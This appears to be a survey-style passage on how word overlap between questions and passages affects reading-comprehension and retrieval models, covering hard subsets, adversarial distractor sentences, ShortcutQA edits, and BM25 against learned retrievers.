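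Schlegel and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to find the sentences needed for an answer, using four measures of word overlap and the sentence's position. On 50 NewsQA questions, it found 68% of the needed sentences, but only 19% of those it selected were needed. On HotpotQA, its F1 for this task was 26, compared with 66 for a neural model that had far more training data. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that neural models can do more than match text.

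BiDAF's scores support that conclusion. A system that always took its answer from the most similar sentence would score close to zero on questions whose answer is in another sentence. BiDAF had an F1 of 66.4 on those questions in SQuAD, so it must often have found the answer in a sentence with fewer shared words. This was still 14 points lower than its F1 on the other questions, and the gap was 20 points on TriviaQA and 6 on NewsQA.

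### How many sentences a question needs

Finding one sentence would not help much if most questions required combining information from several. In *Efficient and Robust Question Answering from Minimal Context over Documents*, Min, Zhong and colleagues (2018) counted the sentences needed to answer 50 random questions from SQuAD and 50 from TriviaQA.

| Sentences needed | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
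| One | 90% | 56% |
| Two | 6% | 28% |
| Three or more | 2% | 4% |
| No answer possible from the text | 2% | 12% |

With samples this small, the true share of questions answerable from one sentence could be from about 79% to 96% for SQuAD and from 42% to 69% for TriviaQA, but the datasets still clearly differ. Min and colleagues' TriviaQA documents averaged 488 sentences, so most questions needed only a tiny part of the text.

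When answering a question requires reading two sentences, the answer is often in the one that shares fewer words with the question. One SQuAD question asks what Tesla Electric Light & Manufacturing did. The company's full name is in one sentence, but the answer is in the next, which calls it "the company".

Even when one sentence is enough to answer a question, a system must still find that sentence, and word matching sometimes fails to. Min and colleagues used a matching method that gives more weight to rare words and phrases. It ranked the answer sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions and 49.8% of NewsQA questions, slightly more than Sugawara and colleagues got by simply counting shared words. A neural model trained to select sentences reached 91.2% and 70.9%, a gain of 10 points on SQuAD and 21 on NewsQA, where matching was less reliable.

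Min and colleagues also measured how much a reading model improves when it receives only the sentence containing the answer. Their simpler model's F1 rose from 79.9 to 84.3 on SQuAD and from 63.8 to 75.5 on NewsQA. Finding the right sentence was thus a small part of the remaining difficulty on SQuAD by 2018, and a larger part on NewsQA.

### The hard subset

Sugawara and colleagues called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two words, and if the answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. They called all other questions easy. The table shows how BiDAF's F1 changes as each condition is applied.

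| | SQuAD | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 77.2 | 56.4 | 49.3 |
| Answer outside the most similar sentence | 66.4 | 53.5 | 45.2 |
| Hard subset (both conditions) | 45.2 | 40.9 | 32.5 |
| Hard questions as a share of the dataset | 15.7% | 30.0% | 59.8% |

On SQuAD, F1 falls by 32 points, but word overlap accounts for only 11 of them. The other 21 come from removing questions on which BiDAF had already earned points with two words. Overlap accounts for 3 of the roughly 16 points lost on NewsQA and 4 of the roughly 17 lost on TriviaQA.

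Removing the questions that a system can answer from two words will almost always lower its score, because it usually answers them correctly from the full question too. This effect can be strong, as shown by the multiple-choice datasets, on which Sugawara and colleagues tested another neural model, the Gated-Attention Reader. On MCTest, a set of children's stories with four options per question, its accuracy was 33.1% when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and 34.9% when it was not, so overlap made practically no difference. Yet its accuracy on the hard subset was 4.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Difficulty alone would only lower accuracy to the level of guessing, so the subset must consist largely of questions selected because this system got them wrong. Accuracy on the hard subset was below chance in all five multiple-choice datasets.

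The SQuAD figures are also slightly inconsistent. The answer was outside the most similar sentence for 23.7% of the questions, and 15.7% were hard, so the condition about the first two words removed the other 8.0%. Even if BiDAF had answered that 8.0% perfectly, its F1 on the hard questions would have been about 49, not 45.2. At least one of the published numbers must be wrong, although a fall from 77 to 49 would still be large.

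Sugawara and colleagues warn against turning the hard subsets into a new benchmark, because filtering out the easy questions may create new biases. They recommend using the two tests while people write questions, and asking questions for which the passage contains several plausible answers.

*Beat the AI* (2020), a later study in which people wrote questions that a model failed to answer, suggests how such selection changes a dataset. The longest sequence of words shared by question and passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD and 2.0 in questions written against RoBERTa, the strongest of the study's three models. The answers were also longer, and fewer of them were dates, names or numbers. Any of these changes could explain a low score on such questions. However, questions with less overlap were harder for all three models, so the effect of overlap was not limited to one model.

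### Accuracy at different levels of overlap

A cleaner approach is to group questions by overlap alone, without looking at any model's answers. Shinoda and colleagues did this in 2021 after training two sizes of BERT, a 2018 language model, on SQuAD. They divided the test questions into bands by each question's overlap with the whole passage, and both models had lower exact match in the low-overlap bands. On two sets of held-out questions, they also compared questions with an overlap of up to 0.3 with all others.

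| Exact match | Overlap up to 0.3 | Overlap above 0.3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT, development set | 72.3 | 80.7 | 8.4 |
| Larger BERT, development set | 78.7 | 87.1 | 8.3 |
| Smaller BERT, test set | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
| Larger BERT, test set | 77.9 | 79.3 | 1.4 |

These differences are much smaller than the drop on the hard subset. Judging from the averages, only about 5% of the development questions and 7% of the test questions had low overlap. The test set has roughly 800 such questions, so random variation could move their score by about three points in either direction, and the differences there may be due to chance. In the test set, the larger model also did better on low-overlap questions than the smaller one did on high-overlap questions.

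Two of Shinoda and colleagues' examples show why overlap with the whole passage predicts errors so weakly. One question, with an overlap of 0.2, asks in what year Chinese Foxconn employees killed themselves. The passage says that several workers "committed suicide" in 2010 and that another employee "killed himself" in 2009. BERT wrongly answered 2009. The other question, with an overlap of 0.88, asks who was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl before Peyton Manning. BERT took its answer from the sentence calling Manning "the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl", but the correct answer, John Elway, was in the next sentence. Both times BERT chose the text whose wording was closer to the question's, but only the first error counts as a failure on a low-overlap question.

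### When the passage contains no answer

SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset, includes questions that the passage does not answer. A system earns credit for these by returning no answer. Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?*, tested both sizes of BERT and an older neural model on SQuAD 2.0. They scored the word overlap between each question and its passage from 0 to 1, giving rare words more weight. With more overlap, the systems did better on questions that the passage answered and worse on those it did not.

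One would expect this reversal from a system that treats shared words as a sign that the passage contains an answer. Such a system would wrongly reject some answerable questions with low overlap and return wrong answers to unanswerable questions with high overlap. The reversal is hard to explain if low overlap simply makes every question harder.

A careful reader might show the same pattern, though. An unanswerable question that shares few words with the passage may be plainly off topic, while one that shares many may differ from it in a single detail, which is harder for anyone to spot. The reversal therefore shows that overlap affects the two kinds of question differently, but not that the models were using a shortcut.

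Overlap also matters less in some datasets. In *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge*, Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2022) tested larger models and found a relationship between overlap and score for the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. They found no clear relationship in ReCoRD, where a system reads a news article and fills in a name missing from a related sentence.

### Are low-overlap questions simply harder?

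Lower scores on low-overlap questions are evidence of a shortcut only if those questions are otherwise about as difficult as the rest. Sugawara and colleagues tested this by labelling the skills needed to answer 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each dataset, without knowing which subset each question came from. They first set aside questions that were ambiguous, unanswerable or had only one candidate answer.

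| Skill needed | SQuAD, easy | SQuAD, hard | NewsQA, easy | NewsQA, hard | TriviaQA, easy | TriviaQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 59% | 22% | 43% | 67% | 45% | 26% |
| Outside knowledge | 23% | 48% | 36% | 22% | 50% | 63% |
| Combining several sentences | 23% | 17% | 36% | 17% | 35% | 37% |

In ten of the twelve datasets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA, hard questions needed outside knowledge more often and word matching less often. They were therefore more demanding, and a system that understood the text but knew less about the world would also do worse on them. NewsQA showed the opposite pattern, which Sugawara and colleagues attribute to variation in the labelling and the large number of ambiguous questions they had set aside. Only 14 easy and 18 hard NewsQA questions remained, so a few different labels could change the result.

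BiDAF's scores on the datasets where it was used had a correlation of 0.27 with the word-matching label and −0.29 with the knowledge label, so each label accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Some of the remaining variation is probably due to the scoring, since four of the 30 hard SQuAD questions had more than one defensible answer, compared with one of the 30 easy ones.

Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern within the low-overlap questions of SQuAD 2.0. All three of their systems answered 531 of these questions correctly, and all three failed on 281. In a sample of 100 from each group, 57% of the failed questions required common-sense knowledge, compared with 12% of those answered correctly. A quarter of the failed questions contained a typing error, compared with 3% of those answered correctly. Typing errors also lower overlap, but they usually cause people little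 trouble.

Kwon and colleagues then rewrote the questions that all three systems had failed to include the missing knowledge, and the larger BERT answered 56% of them correctly. Lack of knowledge may have been the problem, but a hint that connects a question to its passage can give the two more words in common, which could also explain the result.

Questions that require such knowledge are not necessarily hard for people. One low-overlap question in Kwon and colleagues' later paper asks which country was the last to receive a disease, and the passage says that it finally spread to northwestern Russia. To answer, a reader must know that Russia is a country and that a disease "received" by a place has spread there. Most adults would hardly notice these extra steps.

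Human scores at each level of overlap would show whether people also find these questions harder. The closest comparison is in the original SQuAD paper, where Rajpurkar and colleagues grouped questions by how much their grammar differed from that of the answer sentence. They picked a word that appeared in both, then traced the grammatical links from it to the question word in the question and to the answer in the sentence. The difference was the number of links they had to add or remove to make the two paths match. As this number grew, the F1 of their 2016 statistical model fell, while people's scores stayed about the same. This result may not hold for word overlap, because the measure ignores vocabulary. For example, the question about Luther at Wittenberg has a difference of zero, although it uses "went" where the answer sentence uses "thronged".

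All of these systems date from before 2020. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 outscored human participants on several reading subtests, where human accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 89.8%. The subtests are divided by skill, such as decoding words and reading efficiently, rather than by word overlap, so a model could score higher on them without relying less on matching words.

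## Adding misleading text to the passage

Low-overlap questions often need more outside knowledge than other questions, so a lower score on them is weak evidence that a model answers by matching words. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing individual examples. If a model changes its answer after an edit that leaves the question and the correct answer the same, the difficulty of the question cannot be the reason. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) did this for SQuAD by adding a distractor to the end of each passage, which is a sentence that shares words with the question but does not answer it.

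### Building the sentence

One SQuAD question is "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" Jia and Liang turned such questions into distractors in four steps:

1. A program changes the question so that it asks about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that people use in similar ways. Here, "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
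2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list with one answer for each of 26 types. For this question, it picks "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the correct answer.

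The finished sentence contains four of the question's seven words. A careful reader will see that it is about a different company and market, but a system that looks for shared words and a name may well choose "Central Park".

### How far scores fell

Jia and Liang tested 16 published models on 1,000 SQuAD questions. In the milder version, they added one randomly chosen approved sentence to the passage. In the harsher version, they tried up to five sentences on each model and kept the one that produced the worst answer. They left a passage unchanged if the crowdworkers had approved no sentence for it.

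| F1 | Original passage | Random sentence | Most harmful sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Most resistant model | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| Humans | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

Most of the human decline in the harsher version has little to do with the distractors. People make occasional mistakes on any passage, and keeping the worst of up to five attempts makes it likely that one of these mistakes counts. When people answered incorrectly on an edited passage, they took their answer from the added sentence 27.3% of the time, compared with 96.6% for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely. The milder version gives a fairer comparison. Humans lost 3.4 points on it, while the models lost about 29.

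The errors of BiDAF, the neural model from the previous section, suggest that it was comparing the question's wording with the passage's. Jia and Liang looked at questions that an ensemble of BiDAF models had answered correctly before the misleading sentence was added. Of the questions it still answered correctly afterward, 41.5% shared a sequence of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The ensemble was also more likely to stay correct on short questions, probably because changing one word of a short question removes much of its overlap with the added sentence.

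Jia and Liang also used a search program to assemble ten-word strings of gibberish that would mislead a particular model. When the program could draw on the question's words, the average F1 of four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. When it could use only common English words, F1 still fell to 46.1. The program did not deliberately include the question's words in this second case, so the models must have had weaknesses besides their reliance on word overlap.

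Training on distractors helped mainly against distractors of the same kind. After Jia and Liang added unedited statements from step 3 to BiDAF's training data, its F1 in the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and changed the list of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

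*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) tested a more general method: training a model on inputs with small numerical changes. A BERT model trained this way had the paper's best scores on Jia and Liang's passages, but largely because it also did better on the original passages.

### Finding the right sentence and reading it

A model that fails on these passages may be unable to interpret the answer sentence, or it may be taking its answer from the wrong sentence. Sugawara and colleagues ran BiDAF on 3,560 examples from Jia and Liang's dataset, where its F1 was 50.4. In 65.7% of the examples, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On these, BiDAF's F1 rose from 58.2 with the whole passage to 81.1 with only that sentence. The same cut to ordinary SQuAD passages raised F1 only from 80.6 to 82.8.

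BiDAF could therefore usually find the answer when given the answer sentence alone. But keeping only the most similar sentence would not be a good defence, because it would remove the answer in the other 34.3% of the examples. A system that always did this would have an F1 of about 53 (65.7% of 81.1), hardly better than BiDAF's 50.4 with the whole text.

The result also shows that BiDAF was not simply counting shared words, because a program that did only that would have picked the right sentence from the start in the 65.7% of examples where BiDAF recovered. BiDAF probably made errors partly because it represents words as vectors, which makes "NBC" a near match for "ABC". Jia and Liang's program chose its replacement names for this closeness.

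The distractor also adds a second possible answer. Sugawara and colleagues read 60 edited examples and found that only three had a single plausible answer, compared with ten of 60 ordinary SQuAD questions. Cutting the passage removes both the misleading wording and the second answer, so we can't tell from the recovery which of them had misled the model.

Min and colleagues gave two other models the true answer sentence for every question, including those where word matching doesn't find it. F1 rose from 52.6 to 84.2 for one model and from 57.7 to 82.5 for the other, within two points of what each achieved with answer sentences from ordinary SQuAD passages. Most of the loss in F1 therefore came from choosing the wrong sentence. Their sentence-selecting model had chosen correctly for 91.2% of ordinary SQuAD questions, but with misleading text added, its selections raised F1 only to 59.7 and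 58.5.

### Questions meant to need two documents

In HotpotQA, a model receives ten short Wikipedia texts, two of which contain the facts needed for the answer. One question asks what the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A reader should first find out who the father is and then look for the award. But only one of the ten texts mentions such a vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer without identifying the father.

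In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 randomly chosen "bridge" questions, in which a fact from one text leads to the other. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 65%.

To block the shortcut, they added altered copies of the text that contains the answer. For example, one question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. One text names the company, Tata Consultancy Services, and another gives its headquarters as Mumbai. The altered copy changes the headquarters to Delhi and the company's name to "Valencia Street Circuit", the title of an unrelated article. Two texts then describe an Indian technology company and its headquarters, and only the text about Warrier shows which one is relevant.

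Jiang and Bansal also added a genuine text with each borrowed title, so that a model could not recognise the fakes by their unfamiliar titles. The new texts replaced irrelevant ones, which kept the total at ten.

| Exact match on HotpotQA | Original texts | With altered copies | With altered copies, after training on such copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Same model, also trained to mark supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |

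The standard model lost almost 16 points. About 21% of the questions ask for a comparison, such as whether two people are the same age, and Jiang and Bansal left the texts for these unchanged. The loss on the remaining questions was therefore about 20 points. In 96.3% of the new errors, the answer included words from an altered copy.

Training worked better in Jiang and Bansal's experiment than in Jia and Liang's, especially for the model that also had to mark the supporting sentences. That model's score stayed at 43.4 when Jiang and Bansal doubled the number of altered copies. However, the same program made the copies for training and testing, so this was an easier test than changing both the position of the misleading text and the fake answers.

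### Counting the shortcut automatically

Jiang and Bansal judged their 50 questions by hand. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, wrote a rule that a program can apply to a whole dataset. It takes the five words on each side of the answer string and removes the stop words, leaving a set *S*. If *O* is the set of words in *S* that also occur in the question, the question has a word-overlap shortcut when

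|*O*| ≥ 2 and |*O*| / |*S*| ≥ 0.65

At least two words near the answer must therefore occur in the question and make up at least 65% of the words in *S*. Ho and colleagues chose these thresholds using 40 examples they had labelled themselves. They applied the rule to bridge questions in a small version of HotpotQA and in 2WikiMultihopQA, another dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles.

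| | Bridge questions | With the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, small version | 715 | 151 | 21.1% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 5,791 | 56 | 1.0% |

The HotpotQA figure is less than half of the 52% that Jiang and Bansal found, probably because the rule is strict. In the text about Tata Consultancy Services, *S* consists of "business", "solutions", "company", "headquartered", "Maharashtra" and "subsidiary". Only a third of these words, "company" and "headquartered", match the question, so the question has no shortcut under the rule. Yet Jiang and Bansal use it as an example of a shortcut, because none of the irrelevant texts mentions a headquarters.

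The rule can also err in the other direction, because it doesn't check whether another part of the text matches the question equally well. The shares therefore measure how often a pattern appears near the answer, not how many questions a word-matching program would get right.

The choice of threshold can't easily explain so large a contrast between the datasets. It may come from how the questions were produced. Crowdworkers wrote HotpotQA's questions while looking at the two texts, whereas 2WikiMultihopQA's were generated from templates and a database of facts. But 2WikiMultihopQA has shortcuts too. Ho and colleagues found that many of its answers are in the first sentence of a text, and a model can exploit this without matching any words.

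### Rewriting the question instead

*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* also changes the overlap in SQuAD 2.0, but by rewording the questions without changing the passages. Annotators received answerable and unanswerable questions with low overlap and rewrote them using more of the passage's words, without changing their meaning. The overlap coefficient had to rise from at most 0.4 to above 0.85. The resulting test set, ALSQA, has 365 questions, slightly more than half of them answerable.

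One passage, for instance, says that Edward the Confessor set up a man named Ralph as an earl. The question "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" uses nearly the same words, but the passage does not answer it. A model that treats shared words as a sign of an answer will get such questions wrong. The paper therefore has the model decide only whether each question has an answer, and measures reliance on overlap as the difference in accuracy between answerable and unanswerable questions.

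The table shows the results for three sizes of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, after one pass through the training data.

| Accuracy | Small ELECTRA | Base ELECTRA | Large ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD 2.0 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 90.3 |
| ALSQA, answerable questions | 89.5 | 90.8 | 89.5 |
| ALSQA, unanswerable questions | 31.4 | 53.7 | 71.4 |
| Difference between the two ALSQA groups | 58.1 | 37.1 | 18.1 |

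The larger models did much better on the unanswerable questions and no better on the answerable ones, as one would expect if they relied less on overlap. They were better at the task in general, but their advantage in accuracy was 40 points on ALSQA's unanswerable questions and only 18 on ordinary ones. Some of the difference may come from a tendency to call questions answerable whatever their wording. Comparing each rewritten question with its original would show how much.

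The evidence about longer training is weaker. After six passes through the data, the differences were 57.1, 35.9 and 18.8, almost the same as after one. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, training reduced the difference for a BERT model from 93.7 to 18.5.

Among models trained to return the answer itself, longer training reduced the difference on ALSQA for all three sizes of ELECTRA but slightly increased it for both sizes of RoBERTa, a similar model. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for model size in reading comprehension, but only sometimes for longer training.

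### Letting a language model edit the passage

Language models have made misleading text cheap to produce. *Power in Numbers* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write five distractors for each of about 73,000 SQuAD questions. Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, had GPT-4 edit passages in several ways at once:

- It added a distractor that answers a similar question, sometimes with a second sentence to expand on it, at the beginning or end of the passage.
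- It inserted words between the answer and the nearest question word.
- It rewrote the text near the answer to remove words that also occur in the question, except for names.

At most steps, GPT-4 produced several versions, and Levy and colleagues kept the one that most misled GPT-3.5. They then discarded passages in which the edits had changed the correct answer. The resulting dataset, ShortcutQA, has 247 examples from SQuAD and 243 from NewsQA.

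A later version of the dataset includes a question about the year the V&A, a London museum, received the Talbot Hughes collection. The original passage gives the year, 1913, and the name of the collection in the same sentence. The edited passage opens with "In 1998, the V&A received the Picasso collection" and has a sentence of padding between the sentence that gives 1913 and the one that names the Talbot Hughes collection.

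| F1 | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.9 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 23.1 |

GPT-4 lost almost 18 points on SQuAD passages that it had edited itself. GPT-3.5 lost twice as much, but Levy and colleagues had selected the edits to mislead GPT-3.5, so this is not good evidence that stronger models resist them better. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a fairer comparison. Its F1 is low mainly because it answered in long sentences, so Levy and colleagues also checked whether each response contained the correct answer. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost almost as much as GPT-4 on SQuAD, falling from 81.7% to 62.7% while GPT-4 fell from 95.6% to 75.7%.

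Distractors did more harm when the answer sentence also overlapped less with the question. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell by 9.6 points with a simple distractor, by 3.3 points with changes to the answer sentence, and by 23.3 points with the full set of edits. The full set also included longer distractors and a choice of position, which may explain some of the extra drop.

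### Are the edited texts too unnatural?

Editing a passage keeps the subject, the correct answer and most of the text the same, so a model's answers to the same question can be compared before and after the edit. But an edit rarely changes only the overlap. A distractor sentence makes the passage longer, supplies another possible answer and can sound strange. For example, the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the SQuAD passage about Peyton Manning and John Elway. An encyclopedia would not contain this sentence, and a model trained on real articles might reasonably treat every sentence as relevant. The model could then fail because the text is odd, which would be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary passages.

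People read the same strange sentences in Jia and Liang's study and lost only 3.4 points in the milder test, which partly answers this objection. Jia and Liang also checked 100 distractors that had misled BiDAF. Seven had minor grammatical errors, and only one could be read as answering the question, so these flaws cannot explain much of the decline. Jiang and Bansal's added texts closely copy real Wikipedia text, although their facts are sometimes absurd.

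A control experiment by Levy and colleagues addresses the objection more directly. They asked GPT-4 to extend each SQuAD passage and rephrase the answer sentence without trying to exploit any shortcut. GPT-4's own F1 fell from 87.4 to 79.2 on these passages, compared with 69.8 on the misleading ones, so almost half of the 17.6-point loss occurred with neutral edits. The rest does not measure shortcut use alone, because Levy and colleagues picked the most harmful of several misleading edits but did not select among the neutral ones.

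Ho and colleagues' results also show why a control is necessary. To test whether a model relied on the position of the answer, they added a random sentence, unrelated to the question, to each text in 2WikiMultihopQA. The exact match of a model trained only to give answers fell from 72.0 to about 62.

Rewritten questions avoid strange passages but can be awkward. One question in ALSQA is "What area maintains the districts University Town and business districts downtown?" Some errors on such questions may come from clumsy wording rather than high overlap.

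These results don't measure how often ordinary text would mislead a model, and the F1 of 36 doesn't estimate accuracy on real passages, because researchers designed the test passages to cause errors. Still, real passages sometimes contain near matches, such as the one with two dates for the suicides of Foxconn workers. Levy and colleagues also point out that someone could deliberately edit a web page to make a search assistant give a wrong answer. Performance on misleading text would then matter even if such text is otherwise rare.

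### Overlap inside newer models

Levy and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for effects of word overlap in more recent models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They examined the vectors that a model computes for three sentences, rather than its answers to questions. The sentences are an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. A model passes if the vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's.

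Llama and Gemma made errors at every depth of the network, although fewer in the later layers. Rizwan and colleagues also tested models trained to produce vectors for comparing texts. These were almost perfect when the distractor differed from the original mainly in a name, the kind of change that Jia and Liang often made. They did much worse when the distractor differed only in an attribute, such as a colour, or in a relation, such as who did what to whom.

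A model whose vectors for two different sentences are too close together may still answer a question correctly, because it can use other information in the text. This weakness matters more for a search system that chooses passages by comparing vectors, since the system may not retrieve the passage that contains the answer.

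## Keyword search against learned retrieval

A system can find a passage in a large collection by searching for the question's words, or by turning the question and the passages into vectors and looking for the closest match. Keyword search depends entirely on shared words, so it should do best on datasets with high overlap. Several teams have tested this by running both methods on the same questions.

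### How BM25 ranks passages

BM25 is the standard keyword-search formula. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of the probability that a text is relevant. For each question word that occurs in a passage, BM25 adds

weight × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length))

to the passage's score, where *f* is the number of times the word occurs there. The constant *k* controls how quickly repeated occurrences stop adding to the score, and *b* controls how much a long passage loses for its length. According to Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, an earlier model without these adjustments worked reasonably well for short catalogue records of similar length, but full-text search needs them.

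The weight is higher for rarer words. If *n* of the *N* passages in the collection contain the word,

weight = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

In a collection of 1,000 passages, a word that appears in 500 has a weight of 0.7, and a word that appears in ten has a weight of 4.6.

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* gives an example that is hard for keyword search. The question is "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", and the answer is in a 17-word passage about Sala Baker, an actor known for "portraying the villain Sauron in the Lord of the Rings trilogy". Suppose this passage competes with two invented ones in a collection of 1,000, with an average length of 17 words. Suppose also that "rings" occurs in 10 passages, "guy" in 20, "lord" in 30 and "bad" in 50, which gives weights of 4.56, 3.89, 3.49 and 2.99. With stop words removed and the paper's settings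 (*k* = 0.9, *b* = 0.4), the ranking is:

| Passage | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "In Lord of War, the bad guy is also the hero." | lord, bad, guy | 11.1 |
| The passage about Sala Baker | lord, rings | 8.0 |
| "The rings of Saturn are brighter than the rings of Uranus." | rings (twice) | 6.2 |

The Baker passage has exactly the average length, so its score is the sum of two weights. The invented passages are shorter, which raises the value of a single match by 7%. The second occurrence of "rings" adds only 28% to the score of the passage about Saturn.

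The Baker passage is correct but comes second because it uses "villain" where the question uses "bad guy". If the question used "villain", and that word also occurred in ten passages, the Baker passage would score 12.6 and the *Lord of War* passage 3.7. BM25 can therefore succeed or fail on the same request depending on its wording.

### How a learned retriever scores a passage

A learned retriever uses one network to turn the question into a vector and another to do the same for each passage. It scores each passage by taking the dot product of the two vectors, multiplying them number by number and adding the results. If the question's vector is (2, 1), a passage with the vector (3, 1) scores 2×3 + 1×1 = 7 and one with (1, 2) scores 4. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers. The passage vectors do not depend on the question, so a system can compute them once and then quickly compare each new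 question with millions of passages.

Training adjusts the networks so that a question's correct passage scores higher than others. The scores become a probability for the correct passage:

*P* = exp(score of correct passage) / sum of exp(score) over all passages compared

If the network gives two passages scores of 7 and 4, the probability *P* that it assigns to the correct passage is 0.95 if the first is correct and 0.05 if the second is. Training minimises −log *P*, which is much larger in the second case. If the network learns to place "bad guy" near "villain", it can find the Baker passage without an exact word match.

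A learned retriever can also learn to match words, and may need to. Lee and colleagues first trained theirs by taking a sentence out of a passage and having the model pick the passage it came from. For example, the model has to connect a sentence about how "they" are slower than horses but have great stamina with a passage about zebras. In 10% of cases, they left the sentence in the passage so that matching words would help. When they always removed it, the finished system's exact-match score on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points. When they never removed it, the score fell by 6 points, and the system did about as well as BM25.

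### Whether the questioner knew the answer

In 2019, Lee and colleagues compared BM25 with their learned retriever, ORQA, on open-domain versions of five datasets. Both methods searched Wikipedia and passed the results to the same kind of reading model. Three of the datasets are described earlier. The other two are WebQuestions, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions, and CuratedTrec, whose questions come from sources such as search-engine logs. The table shows exact-match scores on the test questions.

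| Dataset | Questioner knew the answer | BM25 | ORQA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 26.5 | 33.3 | +6.8 |
| WebQuestions | No | 17.7 | 36.4 | +18.7 |
| CuratedTrec | No | 21.3 | 30.1 | +8.8 |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 47.1 | 45.0 | −2.1 |
| SQuAD | Yes | 33.2 | 20.2 | −13.0 |

ORQA outperformed BM25 on all three datasets whose questioners were looking for information, but not on the two whose questioners already knew the answer, where BM25 did better. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the hints that people include when they know the answer, and to the size of ORQA's vectors. Each vector has only 128 numbers, too few to record every word in a block of text as precisely as a keyword index does.

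Their examples from Natural Questions show both kinds of error. Asked what the New Orleans Saints' symbol is called, the BM25 system retrieved a passage saying the team "became a symbol for that community" and answered "SkyDome". ORQA found a passage about the team's logo, the fleur-de-lis. But when asked for the publication date of *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down*, ORQA retrieved a passage about an earlier book in the series, while BM25 found the right passage.

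The five datasets also differ in other ways. TriviaQA's questions are longer than those in Natural Questions, which gives BM25 more words to match, whether or not they are hints. On the datasets where BM25 lost, annotators had found the answers with search engines or similar tools, which should have favoured BM25.

### Why Lee and colleagues dropped SQuAD

Much of BM25's 13-point lead over ORQA on SQuAD, which looks like the clearest evidence that overlap favours keyword search, may have another cause. Lee and colleagues also report scores on development questions, which they set aside at random from SQuAD's training data. On those, BM25 scored 28.1 and ORQA 26.5, a gap of 1.6 points. On the test questions, BM25 scored 5.1 points higher than it had on the development questions, and ORQA scored 6.3 points lower. On the other four datasets, the two methods' scores moved in the same direction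 or hardly changed.

Crowdworkers wrote both sets of SQuAD questions from passages they could see, so a difference in overlap is unlikely to explain this. Lee and colleagues point instead to the 536 Wikipedia articles behind SQuAD's 100,000 questions. With so many questions per article, a randomly chosen development question is usually about an article that the training questions also cover. A learned retriever can therefore score well on the development questions by favouring articles covered in training. The test questions come from SQuAD's original development set, where this preference doesn't help and may do harm. BM25 has no training phase, so it cannot acquire such a preference.

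Lee and colleagues urged researchers to stop using SQuAD to train and evaluate complete open-domain systems because its examples are not independent of one another, which violates an assumption of standard training methods. They also consider its high word overlap a problem.

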